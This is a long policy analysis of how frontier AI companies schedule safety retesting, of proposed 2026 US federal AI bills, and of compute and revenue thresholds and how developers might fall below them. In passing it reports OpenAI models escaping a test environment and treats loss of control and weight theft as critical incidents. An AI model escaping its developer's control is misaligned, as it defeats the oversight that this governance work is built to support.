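Companies set their own retesting rules in frontier safety policies, documents that describe how they will detect and control severe risks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted 12 companies that had published one. Early policies scheduled retesting like car servicing, which falls due after a certain distance or a certain time.

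Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 set a three-month interval between tests. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It had used the extra time to improve them, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

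Effective compute combines the amount of training with the quality of the method. Suppose Larkfield trains a second model with 4 × 10^26 operations, twice as many as its first. Better data and algorithms make the new model perform as well as the old recipe would have with 8 × 10^26. Its effective compute is then four times the first model's, but under a law that counts operations, the increase would be only twofold.

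Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) used that fourfold increase as its threshold. A model that reached it on tests in risky subjects counted as "notably more capable" and had to undergo a comprehensive assessment, ideally finished within about a month. The same applied to a model that had accumulated six months of fine-tuning and better ways of using it. A model below both limits needed no further testing unless the officer responsible for the policy decided otherwise.

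Anthropic set the six-month limit because its planned measure of effective compute covered only pre-training, and it had no good measure of later improvements. The company also called effective compute a fairly new concept that it might replace.

The retesting intervals also depended on developers being able to tell how far a model is from a dangerous level. If tests show a wide margin, the company can safely wait until the next round. Anthropic's October 2024 review found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the margin its policy called for, a sixfold increase, and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence.

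### What the current policies require

| Company | When a full assessment or report falls due | What happens in between | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A Risk Report every three to six months | A separate analysis if a new model is significantly more capable than those already analysed | Six months |
| Google DeepMind | Before a new model's first outside release, and for later versions if their abilities rise materially | Checks on versions that have finished a post-training run | None set |
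| OpenAI | Before deployment | Assessment "may take place" at any stage | None set for tests |

The main sections of Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, set no compute interval for retesting. The company instead publishes Risk Reports that cover every model it has released, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. If it concludes between reports that an internal model poses such risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

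*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds that Risk Reports go further than system cards because they assess the overall level of risk. Anthropic commits to reporting its test results for each model, but the policy's section on Risk Reports does not require it to rerun the tests on a model that has been on sale since the last report.

The policy does cover some changes outside the model itself, such as changes to its safeguards. If a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep to that description or record noteworthy departures from it, usually in the next report. The public would therefore learn that a safety filter had been weakened, but possibly several months later.

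Google DeepMind has also dropped its fixed intervals. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), after post-training runs the company compares versions on measures such as size and general benchmark scores, and may add lighter versions of its danger tests. It repeats the full assessment if the model has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and if the company believes this could undermine its reasons for accepting the risks. It may test more often if progress speeds up.

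This is the kind of test for a "substantial modification" that SB 53 leaves each large developer to write. Its strength is that new training triggers the check. But the two conditions leave the decision to the company, and a new system prompt or tool doesn't trigger the check because it involves no post-training run. Google DeepMind tries to cover such changes by giving the model suitable tools and inference compute during the original tests.

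OpenAI's rules depend more on a model's abilities and stage of development than on dates. Under its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model can reach a "High" or a "Critical" level. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI's separate governance framework sets an interval for reviewing reports but not for testing models.

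In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work after finding that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for hacking. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company halted for two weeks the reinforcement learning intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs.

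OpenAI then gathered more evidence and ran further tests. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical level. No schedule prompted this retest; the company already suspected that the model was dangerous. A rule based on abilities works best in such cases and less well for a change that nobody suspects, as with GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, again arranges safeguards by stage, from sealed test environments during research to protection against misuse after release.

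### Intervals and the pace of releases

Whether retesting after a fourfold or sixfold increase in effective compute is frequent enough depends on how fast effective compute grows. Anthropic's current policy gives an example in which a normal year brings three times as much compute and three times better algorithms, a ninefold gain. At that steady rate, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months and a sixfold increase nearly ten. If AI research doubled the rate of progress, the yearly gain would be 81-fold, and those times would fall to about four and five months.

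At the normal rate, companies would usually have reached the calendar limits first. The compute limits mattered mainly when a company trained a much larger model and exceeded the limit in a single step. Their one advantage was that companies would reach them sooner as progress accelerated, while a limit in months stays the same however fast models change.

Six months is a long time between tests by present standards. OpenAI's three major releases between June and September 2026 would all fit within it. DeepSeek released ten versions under one name, about two months apart, so a customer could use three versions between tests. The faulty GPT-4o update was in service for roughly four days, so a periodic check would have caught it only by luck.

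Requiring full assessments more often would not solve the problem either. Anthropic's earlier policy allowed about a month for a comprehensive assessment. A company that took that long to assess each update, and released updates every ten weeks as GPT-4o's developer did, would spend more than 40% of its time on assessments. Anthropic's experience with the three-month interval suggests that their quality would also suffer.

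A better fit would be a light automated check on every update, with a full assessment whenever the check finds something and at least every six months. Google DeepMind's policy includes much of the update-based testing but sets no deadline, while Anthropic's sets a deadline for its reports. Neither policy lists a new tool or a larger inference budget as a reason to retest, so both would still need something like the component trigger.

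Companies can also change these rules themselves. Anthropic describes its scaling policy as voluntary and deals with SB 53 in a separate document, so California may not be able to enforce the three-to-six-month interval. The company issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and it can publish a new version as late as the day that version takes effect.

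## US federal bills of 2026: approval before release, or evaluators inside the company

A company can change its own retesting policy whenever it likes, but several federal laws proposed by members of Congress in the second half of 2026 would leave it less choice. The main bills are the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, and Anthropic circulated a draft of its own. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that would evaluate advanced models and could block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in how early the government would learn about a model and how soon it could act.

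| Proposal | Whom it covers | When the government first learns of a model | When it can first stop something | What happens when a released model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Anyone training a model above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger spenders | At release, unless the developer reports a risk or incident sooner | During development, if the danger is imminent | A new report, if the change is "substantial" under the regulator's criteria |
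| MONITOR Act | Developers of the most advanced models | At the latest, when the developer seeks approval | Before release, by withholding approval | A new approval, if the changed version counts as a new release |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers of frontier models | Potentially during development, through evaluators inside the company | When a model poses a serious and immediate danger | Evaluators already in place can examine the change |
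| Anthropic's draft | Frontier labs | When an outside evaluator reports an imminent danger | At release or in use, once a court agrees | The next periodic evaluation can pick it up |

None of these bills was law as of 5 December 2026. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

### The FRONTIER Act: reports at release, emergency orders at any time

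Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, seven weeks after its discussion draft, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* recounts. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version in detail. That version covers anyone who has begun training a model above 10^26 operations, as California's SB 53 does, but it sorts the larger companies mainly by spending. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development costs over the previous three years. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A start-up that has spent billions but sells little would have the heavier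 duties, though it would not under California's $500 million revenue test. Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, spent $200 million on its training run, so it would count as large only if its other AI costs came to at least another $800 million.

The bill would require every frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Large frontier developers would also have to register with the regulator, publish a safety framework, report catastrophic risks from their models, including those they use only internally, and undergo a yearly audit, as Illinois will require from 2028. Unlike President Biden's 2023 order, the bill would not require companies to tell the government about planned training runs.

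Incident reports could reveal problems earlier. The bill counts the theft of weights and loss of control as critical incidents, and the summary doesn't require that anyone be hurt first. Under that wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report the July escape of its models.

The very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the regulator, and give it access to internal records at any time. If the organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding.

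This power extends to training, which no state law does. But the Secretary needs evidence of a "present or impending" catastrophe, and there is little such evidence while a model is still being trained, so most orders would probably follow a bad test result or an incident.

California lets companies define a substantial modification themselves, whereas the July bill would give the regulator 180 days to write the criteria. Those criteria would also affect who is covered, because the 10^26 total includes the original training run and any later "substantial modification". SB 53 covers a model that passes 10^26 only through later reinforcement learning, but the FRONTIER Act might not if the regulator's criteria did not treat that training as substantial.

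The updated bill treats the states differently. The July version would have stopped them from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers, a restriction aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws, so a company could face federal and state triggers for the same release. They also describe the updated FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

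### The MONITOR Act: approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release from his office carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

When officials are unsure about a model, the FRONTIER Act lets it go on sale unless the government can show an imminent catastrophe, while licensing keeps it off the market until the government is satisfied. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The administration's testing scheme is officially voluntary, but the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

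A licence is useful only if the tests behind it are good. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about OpenAI's proposed federal framework. The framework's main requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on methods that do not exist yet. Without good tests, an agency could approve or hold up every model.

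A duty triggered at release also comes late for some dangers. For example, a requirement to get approval before release would not by itself have applied to OpenAI's models when they escaped from a test environment.

Approval before release is hard to apply to models that change often. OpenAI changed GPT-4o about every ten weeks. A regulator that required a new approval for each version would have a backlog within months, and if it approved the model only once, the approved version would soon be replaced. A licence could instead cover a stated range of later changes, as the FDA's change control plans do for medical devices.

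### The SAFE AI Act: government evaluators in the building

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. By 4 December they had a discussion draft, a text for comment that has not been formally introduced. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

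The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies continuously, which avoids much of the difficulty over dates. An evaluator with good access can watch a model through training, see engineers start using it, and notice when an update changes its behaviour, whether or not anyone has called the update substantial. Schiff backed a similar idea in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), calling independent monitors within the companies one of the most promising suggestions and arguing that the law should require them.

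The emergency power, however, applies only to serious and immediate danger, so an evaluator who found slow, worrying trends might only be able to keep watching. Evaluators would also know the companies' most valuable secrets, a problem similar to the one federal officials faced with quarterly reports.

Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028. The executive branch is moving faster with a weaker version, in which the auditors would work for the companies that hire them. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

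### Anthropic's draft and the power to block

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each lab and its frontier models. The labs could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell Commerce.

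The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 uses to define catastrophic risk. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

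Safety advocates objected strongly. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require it to weigh the harm of not blocking the model.

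The evaluators drew criticism too, because they could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, is more optimistic about a market in outside experts, which it thinks would attract talented people and adapt as the technology changes. But it was defending the July FRONTIER Act, under which verifiers need a licence that a regulator can revoke if they are too easy on their clients.

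Anthropic's wish to involve a judge is reasonable, given that the government had already used an export law to shut down two of its models. Hashim acknowledges this history but sees the draft as self-protection. The FRONTIER Act seems to address the same worry with less delay. It lets the Secretary act first, then gives the developer an expedited hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order. When a model is already loose, the Secretary's ability to act before the hearing could matter more than anything else in the bill.

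After the criticism, Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. Hashim also says the draft has good provisions on security and the risks of automated AI research. The draft is still a company proposal that no member of Congress has introduced.

### A trigger that acts on the speed of improvement

Most triggers described so far respond to an event, a date, a threshold or a change to a single model. Some proposals now respond to how quickly models are improving. Their supporters worry that each new model speeds up work on the next one, so models' abilities could grow faster than people can test them.

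The mildest proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would require only measurement. It would direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how far AI systems develop later models by themselves, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. The SAFE AI Act would go much further by letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

In a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a middle course in which a company that had made a much stronger model would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, and other work could continue during the wait. The essay also called for a government power to block risky training, which goes further than Anthropic's October draft.

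The trigger in this plan is the size of the step from one model to the next, and the wait that follows limits how quickly developers can take such steps. Someone would have to define how large a step counts as "much stronger", and there is no agreed way to measure that.

Operations are the easiest to count, but counting them misses gains from better algorithms. Effective compute includes those gains, though Anthropic had no good measure of what post-training adds. The most direct measure would be the model's performance on the work in question, such as writing research code and running experiments. But a company could make a jump in performance look small by testing with a low token limit, so the evaluators would have to control the tests.

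The baseline matters just as much. If the limit is a fourfold increase and Larkfield produces an internal version every month that is 1.2 times as strong as the last, a rule that compares each version only with the previous one will never be triggered. If the rule instead compares each version with the model that last completed a wait, the eighth version exceeds the limit because it is 4.3 times as strong.

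A fixed wait would also delay more progress as AI development sped up. At the normal pace given in Anthropic's scaling policy, a 90-day wait would take up 39% of the time needed for a fourfold increase in effective compute. If progress doubled in speed, it would take up 78%. The wait would delay progress by less than its full length, because staff and older models would keep working.

The wait would be awkward to enforce because the same coding assistant can write both billing systems and training programs, and only internal logs would show which it had written. Amodei's plan includes evaluators inside the labs, and the wait seems unlikely to work without them. The rule would also need to cover rivals, because if Larkfield released its new model during the wait, other companies could use it to build their own successors while Larkfield could not.

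### Open weights and later versions

Developers who publish their model weights have two reasons to dislike these bills, both raised in the fight over SB 1047. A licence is a heavy burden for a model that earns no revenue, and a regulator may be slow to approve a release that nobody can undo. Meanwhile, Americans could still download foreign models such as Moonshot's Kimi.

The irreversibility of release is also the best argument for a licence. An emergency order can't recall published weights, so for open models the decision before release matters most. The point about foreign models is stronger, at least where an equally capable model is already available. A regulator could account for that by assessing what danger the new model adds.

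Liability is harder to assign. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If a stranger fine-tuned Larkfield's open model and the altered version broke into a hospital's network, Larkfield could fairly say that it never trained that model. Supporters could answer that developers should expect such changes because removing safeguards costs very little, as the experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo showed. That answer works for cheap, predictable changes but not for Composer 2, which Cursor trained with about three times the original compute. Congress could set a threshold between these cases, above which the modifier would be responsible for what its own training added.

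### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. Leading labs can afford auditors and lawyers and can withstand a 90-day wait, but a smaller competitor may not be able to.

The July FRONTIER Act would partly spare smaller companies, because only companies that have spent $10 billion on AI would have to retain a verifier. A flat licence would not spare them unless its threshold were high. The effect of a speed trigger would depend on its baseline. If the rule compared each model with its developer's previous one, a company far behind might have to wait because it needed a tenfold jump to catch up, while the leader moved ahead in smaller steps. If the rule compared each model with the best one in the industry,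 only companies pushing past the leader would have to wait.

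## Companies and models close to a threshold

David Sacks's complaint about smaller companies applies to any rule that takes effect at a fixed size. Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer has all of a large developer's duties if it earned $501 million last year and none of them if it earned $499 million. Compute thresholds work the same way. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk in a model trained with 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP but not in one trained with 9.9 × 10^24, though users could not tell the two apart.

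A company just below a threshold takes on extra duties if it grows past it, so it may stay small or grow in ways the law doesn't count. Economists call the resulting cluster of companies just below the threshold "bunching".

### French firms with 49 employees

Many French labour laws applied only to firms with 50 or more employees. A firm that hired its fiftieth worker had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and to prepare a formal plan before large layoffs. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 to measure the effect of these rules. In one year of their data, roughly 400 firms had 49 employees and only about 160 had 50.

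Their model assumes that better managers can run larger firms. A manager whose ideal firm size is 52 employees compares the profit from 52, with the duties, to the profit from 49 without them, and often picks 49. A manager whose ideal size is 200 accepts the duties but hires somewhat fewer people, because each one now costs more. The economists estimated that the duties cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour, and cost the French economy 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall to absorb the cost. When wages can't fall, firms cut jobs instead.

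France has thousands of firms of about this size, but only a handful of companies train the largest AI models, so no similar bulge could show up in AI statistics. An AI company's incentive to stay below a threshold still depends on how heavy the duties above it are and how much the company would give up to avoid them.

SB 53's revenue threshold should give companies little reason to limit their sales. Turning away $20 million in sales would cost a company more than writing a safety framework.

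A company just above a compute threshold can get below it by giving up little compute. One planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could stop at 9.9 × 10^25, a cut of about 6%. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, the company would make up the difference in under three weeks. Under SB 53, a developer that already publishes detailed system cards would gain little by doing this. Companies would have more reason to stay below the threshold if passing it meant waiting for a federal licence.

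### Two estimates of one training run

A company near a compute threshold may not know which side it is on. Erben and colleagues describe two accepted ways to estimate training compute. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieved, and the running time. The parameter method estimates compute (C) from the model's size (P) and the amount of training data (D), as in the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D. On average, the two results differ by a factor of about 1.4.

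Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion weights on 14 trillion tokens. The parameter method gives 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. The company ran 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, for 34 days at 40% of that speed. The hardware method therefore gives about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, and the company could use either method in good faith.

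The European Commission lets a provider choose how to estimate training compute, as long as the estimate is within a 30% margin. A model reported at 8.4 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used up to 1.09 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. The Commission could address this by requiring notice from any company whose estimate plus its margin reaches the threshold, meaning any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24. Some companies would still fall close to the new cutoff, but the notice is short, so having to file one would be a small burden. SB 53 doesn't prescribe an estimation method.

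Whether a model crosses a compute threshold depends on which compute counts as well as on the arithmetic. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists questions that a compute rule has to settle. Does the compute used to generate synthetic training data count? If a run crashes and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, does the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, does all the compute used to run it become training compute?

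The Commission has answered several of these questions for Europe, but California has not. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states with identical-looking thresholds could give different answers. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations for training and another 2 × 10^25 to generate the training data. If New York counted the data and California didn't, the model would be a frontier model only in New York. A company that wants to stay below the threshold could also pick the most favourable reading of unclear rules. Regulators would then have to audit training records, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that this would make anyone safer.

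### Reaching the frontier from below

Some techniques let a developer build a stronger model without increasing the compute that a law counts. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four groups of these techniques and proposes a legal remedy for each.

| Technique | Proposed remedy | Position in current law |
|---|---|---|
| A large amount of further training on a model that started below the threshold | Count the further training once it exceeds 15% of the original compute | SB 53 and the EU rules count it, with no 15% minimum |
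| Using an existing model to help train a new one | Assume that this saved up to ten times the compute | The EU lets providers leave out the older model's training; SB 53 does not address the question |
| Enlarging an existing model instead of training a large one from scratch | Count both stages, and allow for a saving of 20% to 76% | Both laws appear to count both stages, but neither adjusts for the saving |
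| Using more compute for each answer | Take this compute into account when applying the threshold | Neither law counts it |

The 15% figure comes from experiments in which fine-tuning produced a statistically significant improvement, of about 2%, once it reached 14.4% of the original compute. Pistillo and Villalobos wrote mainly about President Biden's order, which left the status of fine-tuning unclear. Legislators have since dealt with that problem better than the proposal would have, because a 15% minimum would have given companies another threshold to stay under.

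The adjustments for savings are harder to apply. If a developer enlarges a model and uses 5 × 10^25 operations in total, a saving of 20% makes the model equivalent to one trained from scratch with 6.3 × 10^25 operations, and a saving of 76% makes it equivalent to one trained with 2.1 × 10^26. The California threshold lies between the two, so whether the law applies depends on which estimate is used. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure savings.

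A tenfold adjustment for reused models would also affect companies that aren't trying to avoid the threshold. If a small European firm used 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model on a larger model's answers, its adjusted total would be 1.1 × 10^25, and the Commission would presume systemic risk. Many developers train this way to save money, and most of the resulting models are far less capable than the most advanced ones.

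Compute used for answers is the largest of these gaps. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the most efficient amount of compute per answer usually substitutes for a roughly 100-fold increase in training compute, the same saving as in Ansari's hypothetical example. Because every answer then costs more, the technique is poorly suited to running a chatbot for millions of people but workable for attacking one valuable problem, the use that worries regulators more.

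A law could also prohibit avoidance directly. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant online platforms, forbids companies from splitting up their services to stay below its thresholds. A similar ban for AI would have to distinguish avoidance from ordinary efficiency improvements, since every developer wants to get the same capability from less compute.

### Frontier models with under 10^26 operations

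A model can fall below a threshold without anyone trying to avoid it. In December 2026, Anthropic's Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes a further remark that many models used "considerably less" and reports a clarification on social media that the totals include post-training.

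SB 53 therefore requires no transparency report for most of the Claude models released in 2026. Anthropic still treats itself as a frontier developer, has published an SB 53 framework, and publishes system cards for its models. A commenter in the same thread thinks the larger Mythos and Fable models may well exceed the threshold.

The figures don't suggest that Anthropic was bunching just below the threshold. A company trying to avoid the threshold would use just under 10^26 operations, not considerably less. Anthropic would also gain little by staying below it, because the law already covers Anthropic as a company.

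The larger problem is a company that trains equally strong models without ever exceeding 10^26 operations. SB 53 wouldn't cover it, even if it earned billions of dollars a year, so it would need no framework and have no duty to report incidents. The EU threshold is ten times lower and would probably cover such a company. If not, the Commission could designate its models individually.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, projected in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that about 10 models would have passed 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Pistillo and Villalobos, using Epoch's data, had counted about 20 models above 10^25 operations at the end of 2024 and none known above 10^26.

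Kaplan's statement is a reason to lower these figures, because Epoch has to rely on public information for companies that keep their totals secret. If outsiders have overestimated other companies' compute as they did Anthropic's, fewer models have passed 10^26 than Epoch thought. But the projection is based on growth in spending, which hasn't stopped, so the increase would still come, perhaps a year or two later than projected.

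Within a few years, the threshold could therefore miss strong models while covering weaker ones. In 2026, some of the strongest models in the world already fall below it. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a developer in 2029 could match a 2026 model trained with 10^26 operations by using about 4 × 10^24. A 2029 model trained with 10^26 operations might be well behind the leaders, but the law would still cover it.

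### Averages and slow exits

Other laws have dealt for years with companies that hover around a threshold. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every six months, platforms must publish their average monthly users over the previous six months, so one popular month doesn't bring a small platform under these duties. A platform has four months to comply after the Commission designates it, and it remains designated until its average has stayed below 45 million for a full year. Stripchat, an adult video site, lost its designation in 2025 under this provision.

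The Digital Markets Act uses a longer look-back period. It presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it meets several tests. One is turnover in the Union of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last financial year. Another is that the company's service had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in each of the last three years.

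American bank rules set a stricter test for leaving a category than for entering it. The Federal Reserve applies tougher standards to banking groups whose assets average at least $100 billion over four quarters. A group leaves the category only after its assets have been below $100 billion for four quarters in a row. A thermostat works on the same principle, turning the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 so that the boiler doesn't constantly switch on and off.

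SB 53 has no such gap. Only revenue from the previous calendar year counts. Merrow, a hypothetical company that has trained a frontier model, earns $480 million in 2026, $520 million in 2027 and $490 million in 2028, after earning less than $480 million in every earlier year. The table compares SB 53 with a three-year average and with a rule under which a large developer keeps that status until its revenue has been at or below $500 million for two years in a row.

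| Year | Revenue the year before | SB 53 | Three-year average | Slow exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $480 million | Not large | Not large (average below $480 million) | Not large |
| 2028 | $520 million | Large | Not large (below $494 million) | Large |
| 2029 | $490 million | Not large | Not large ($497 million) | Large |

Under SB 53, Merrow has no large-developer duties in 2027, the year its revenue is above the threshold. From 1 January 2028 it must have a published framework, and that year it must also send the state summaries of any internal-use assessments, even though its revenue is falling back below the threshold. These duties end on 1 January 2029. If Merrow has a new model ready in December 2028, it could wait until January to release it and publish only the basic transparency report instead of the full one.

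A three-year average spares Merrow this year of duties, which seems reasonable for a company that passed the threshold once by 4%. A two-year average would work badly because it would make Merrow a large developer in 2029, after its revenue had fallen. Merrow's average for 2026 and 2027 is exactly $500 million, which isn't "more than" the threshold, but its average for 2027 and 2028 is $505 million.

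More seriously, averages are slow to include a fast-growing company. Larkfield, the hypothetical developer from earlier examples, earned $300 million in 2025 and $700 million in 2026. If it earned $100 million in 2024, its three-year average is $367 million, so under an averaging rule it would not have to publish a framework in 2027. SB 53, by contrast, makes it a large developer on 1 January of that year.

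Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 during such a delay. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, the bank's parent company grew from $71 billion in assets to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, but wasn't due to face a supervisory stress test until 2024, three years after it passed $100 billion. Transition periods and a two-year testing cycle caused that delay, but using an average would add further delay.

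France has gone furthest in delaying duties for firms that cross a threshold. Since 2020, many of its duties based on number of employees have applied only after a firm has reached the threshold for five calendar years in a row, and one year below it restarts the count. Under a similar rule, an AI company could go from its first model to the frontier before the duties applied.

The slow exit suits AI better. It covers Merrow as promptly as SB 53 does, keeps it from dropping its framework after one weak year, and removes the reason to delay a release until January. Merrow would have duties in 2029 that a competitor with the same revenue might not, but it would already have written the framework and would only have to follow it.

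None of these methods helps with a compute threshold, because a model's cumulative training compute can't fall. The EU AI Act does let a provider request a reassessment if the Commission itself designated the model, but only after six months and with new and detailed reasons. SB 53 gives frontier developers no similar option.

### Moving the threshold

The significance of 10^26 operations will change each year, so lawmakers could update the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend setting it to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing it regularly. A law could also define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that including every model within a factor of ten of that run would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. They expect a fixed threshold of 10^26 to cover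 between 45 and 148 models by the end of 2028.

A relative threshold keeps a regulator's workload steady but makes planning harder for companies. A company that starts a run in September can't know what a competitor will finish in November. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, and Kaplan's figures show how wrong public estimates can be. A model that can help make a weapon in 2026 can still do so in 2028, even after larger models have raised the threshold above it.

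Legislators would also have to agree on whether to raise the threshold, which Epoch's projection supports, or lower it, which Kaplan's statement supports. Anthropic's October 2026 draft bill used a threshold of 10^25 operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Anthropic's own totals may explain the choice, since a threshold of 10^26 would have missed most of its models that year. Sacks's prediction is plausible, because more companies will be able to afford 10^25 operations as computing gets cheaper.

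The European Commission can amend the EU threshold without a new law. California's Department of Technology can only advise, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will have to comment on a threshold that Kaplan's statement, published four weeks before the deadline, has called into question.

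Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that even an expert and well-funded regulator could keep a compute threshold accurate. Updating the number helps if the right amount of compute changes, but not if compute becomes a worse guide to a model's ability. Their example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which improved greatly on earlier models in mathematics and coding by reasoning for longer before it answered. The much smaller o1-mini also outperformed many frontier models on those subjects, and it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

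### Rebuttal and capability tests

A regulator can instead keep a rough threshold and let companies argue that it shouldn't apply to them, as the EU AI Act does for models presumed to carry systemic risk. The Digital Markets Act has a similar procedure. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used it to argue that its market value was a poor measure of its power in Europe, since most of that value came from its business in China. The Commission rejected the argument, and the EU's General Court agreed with the Commission in July 2024.

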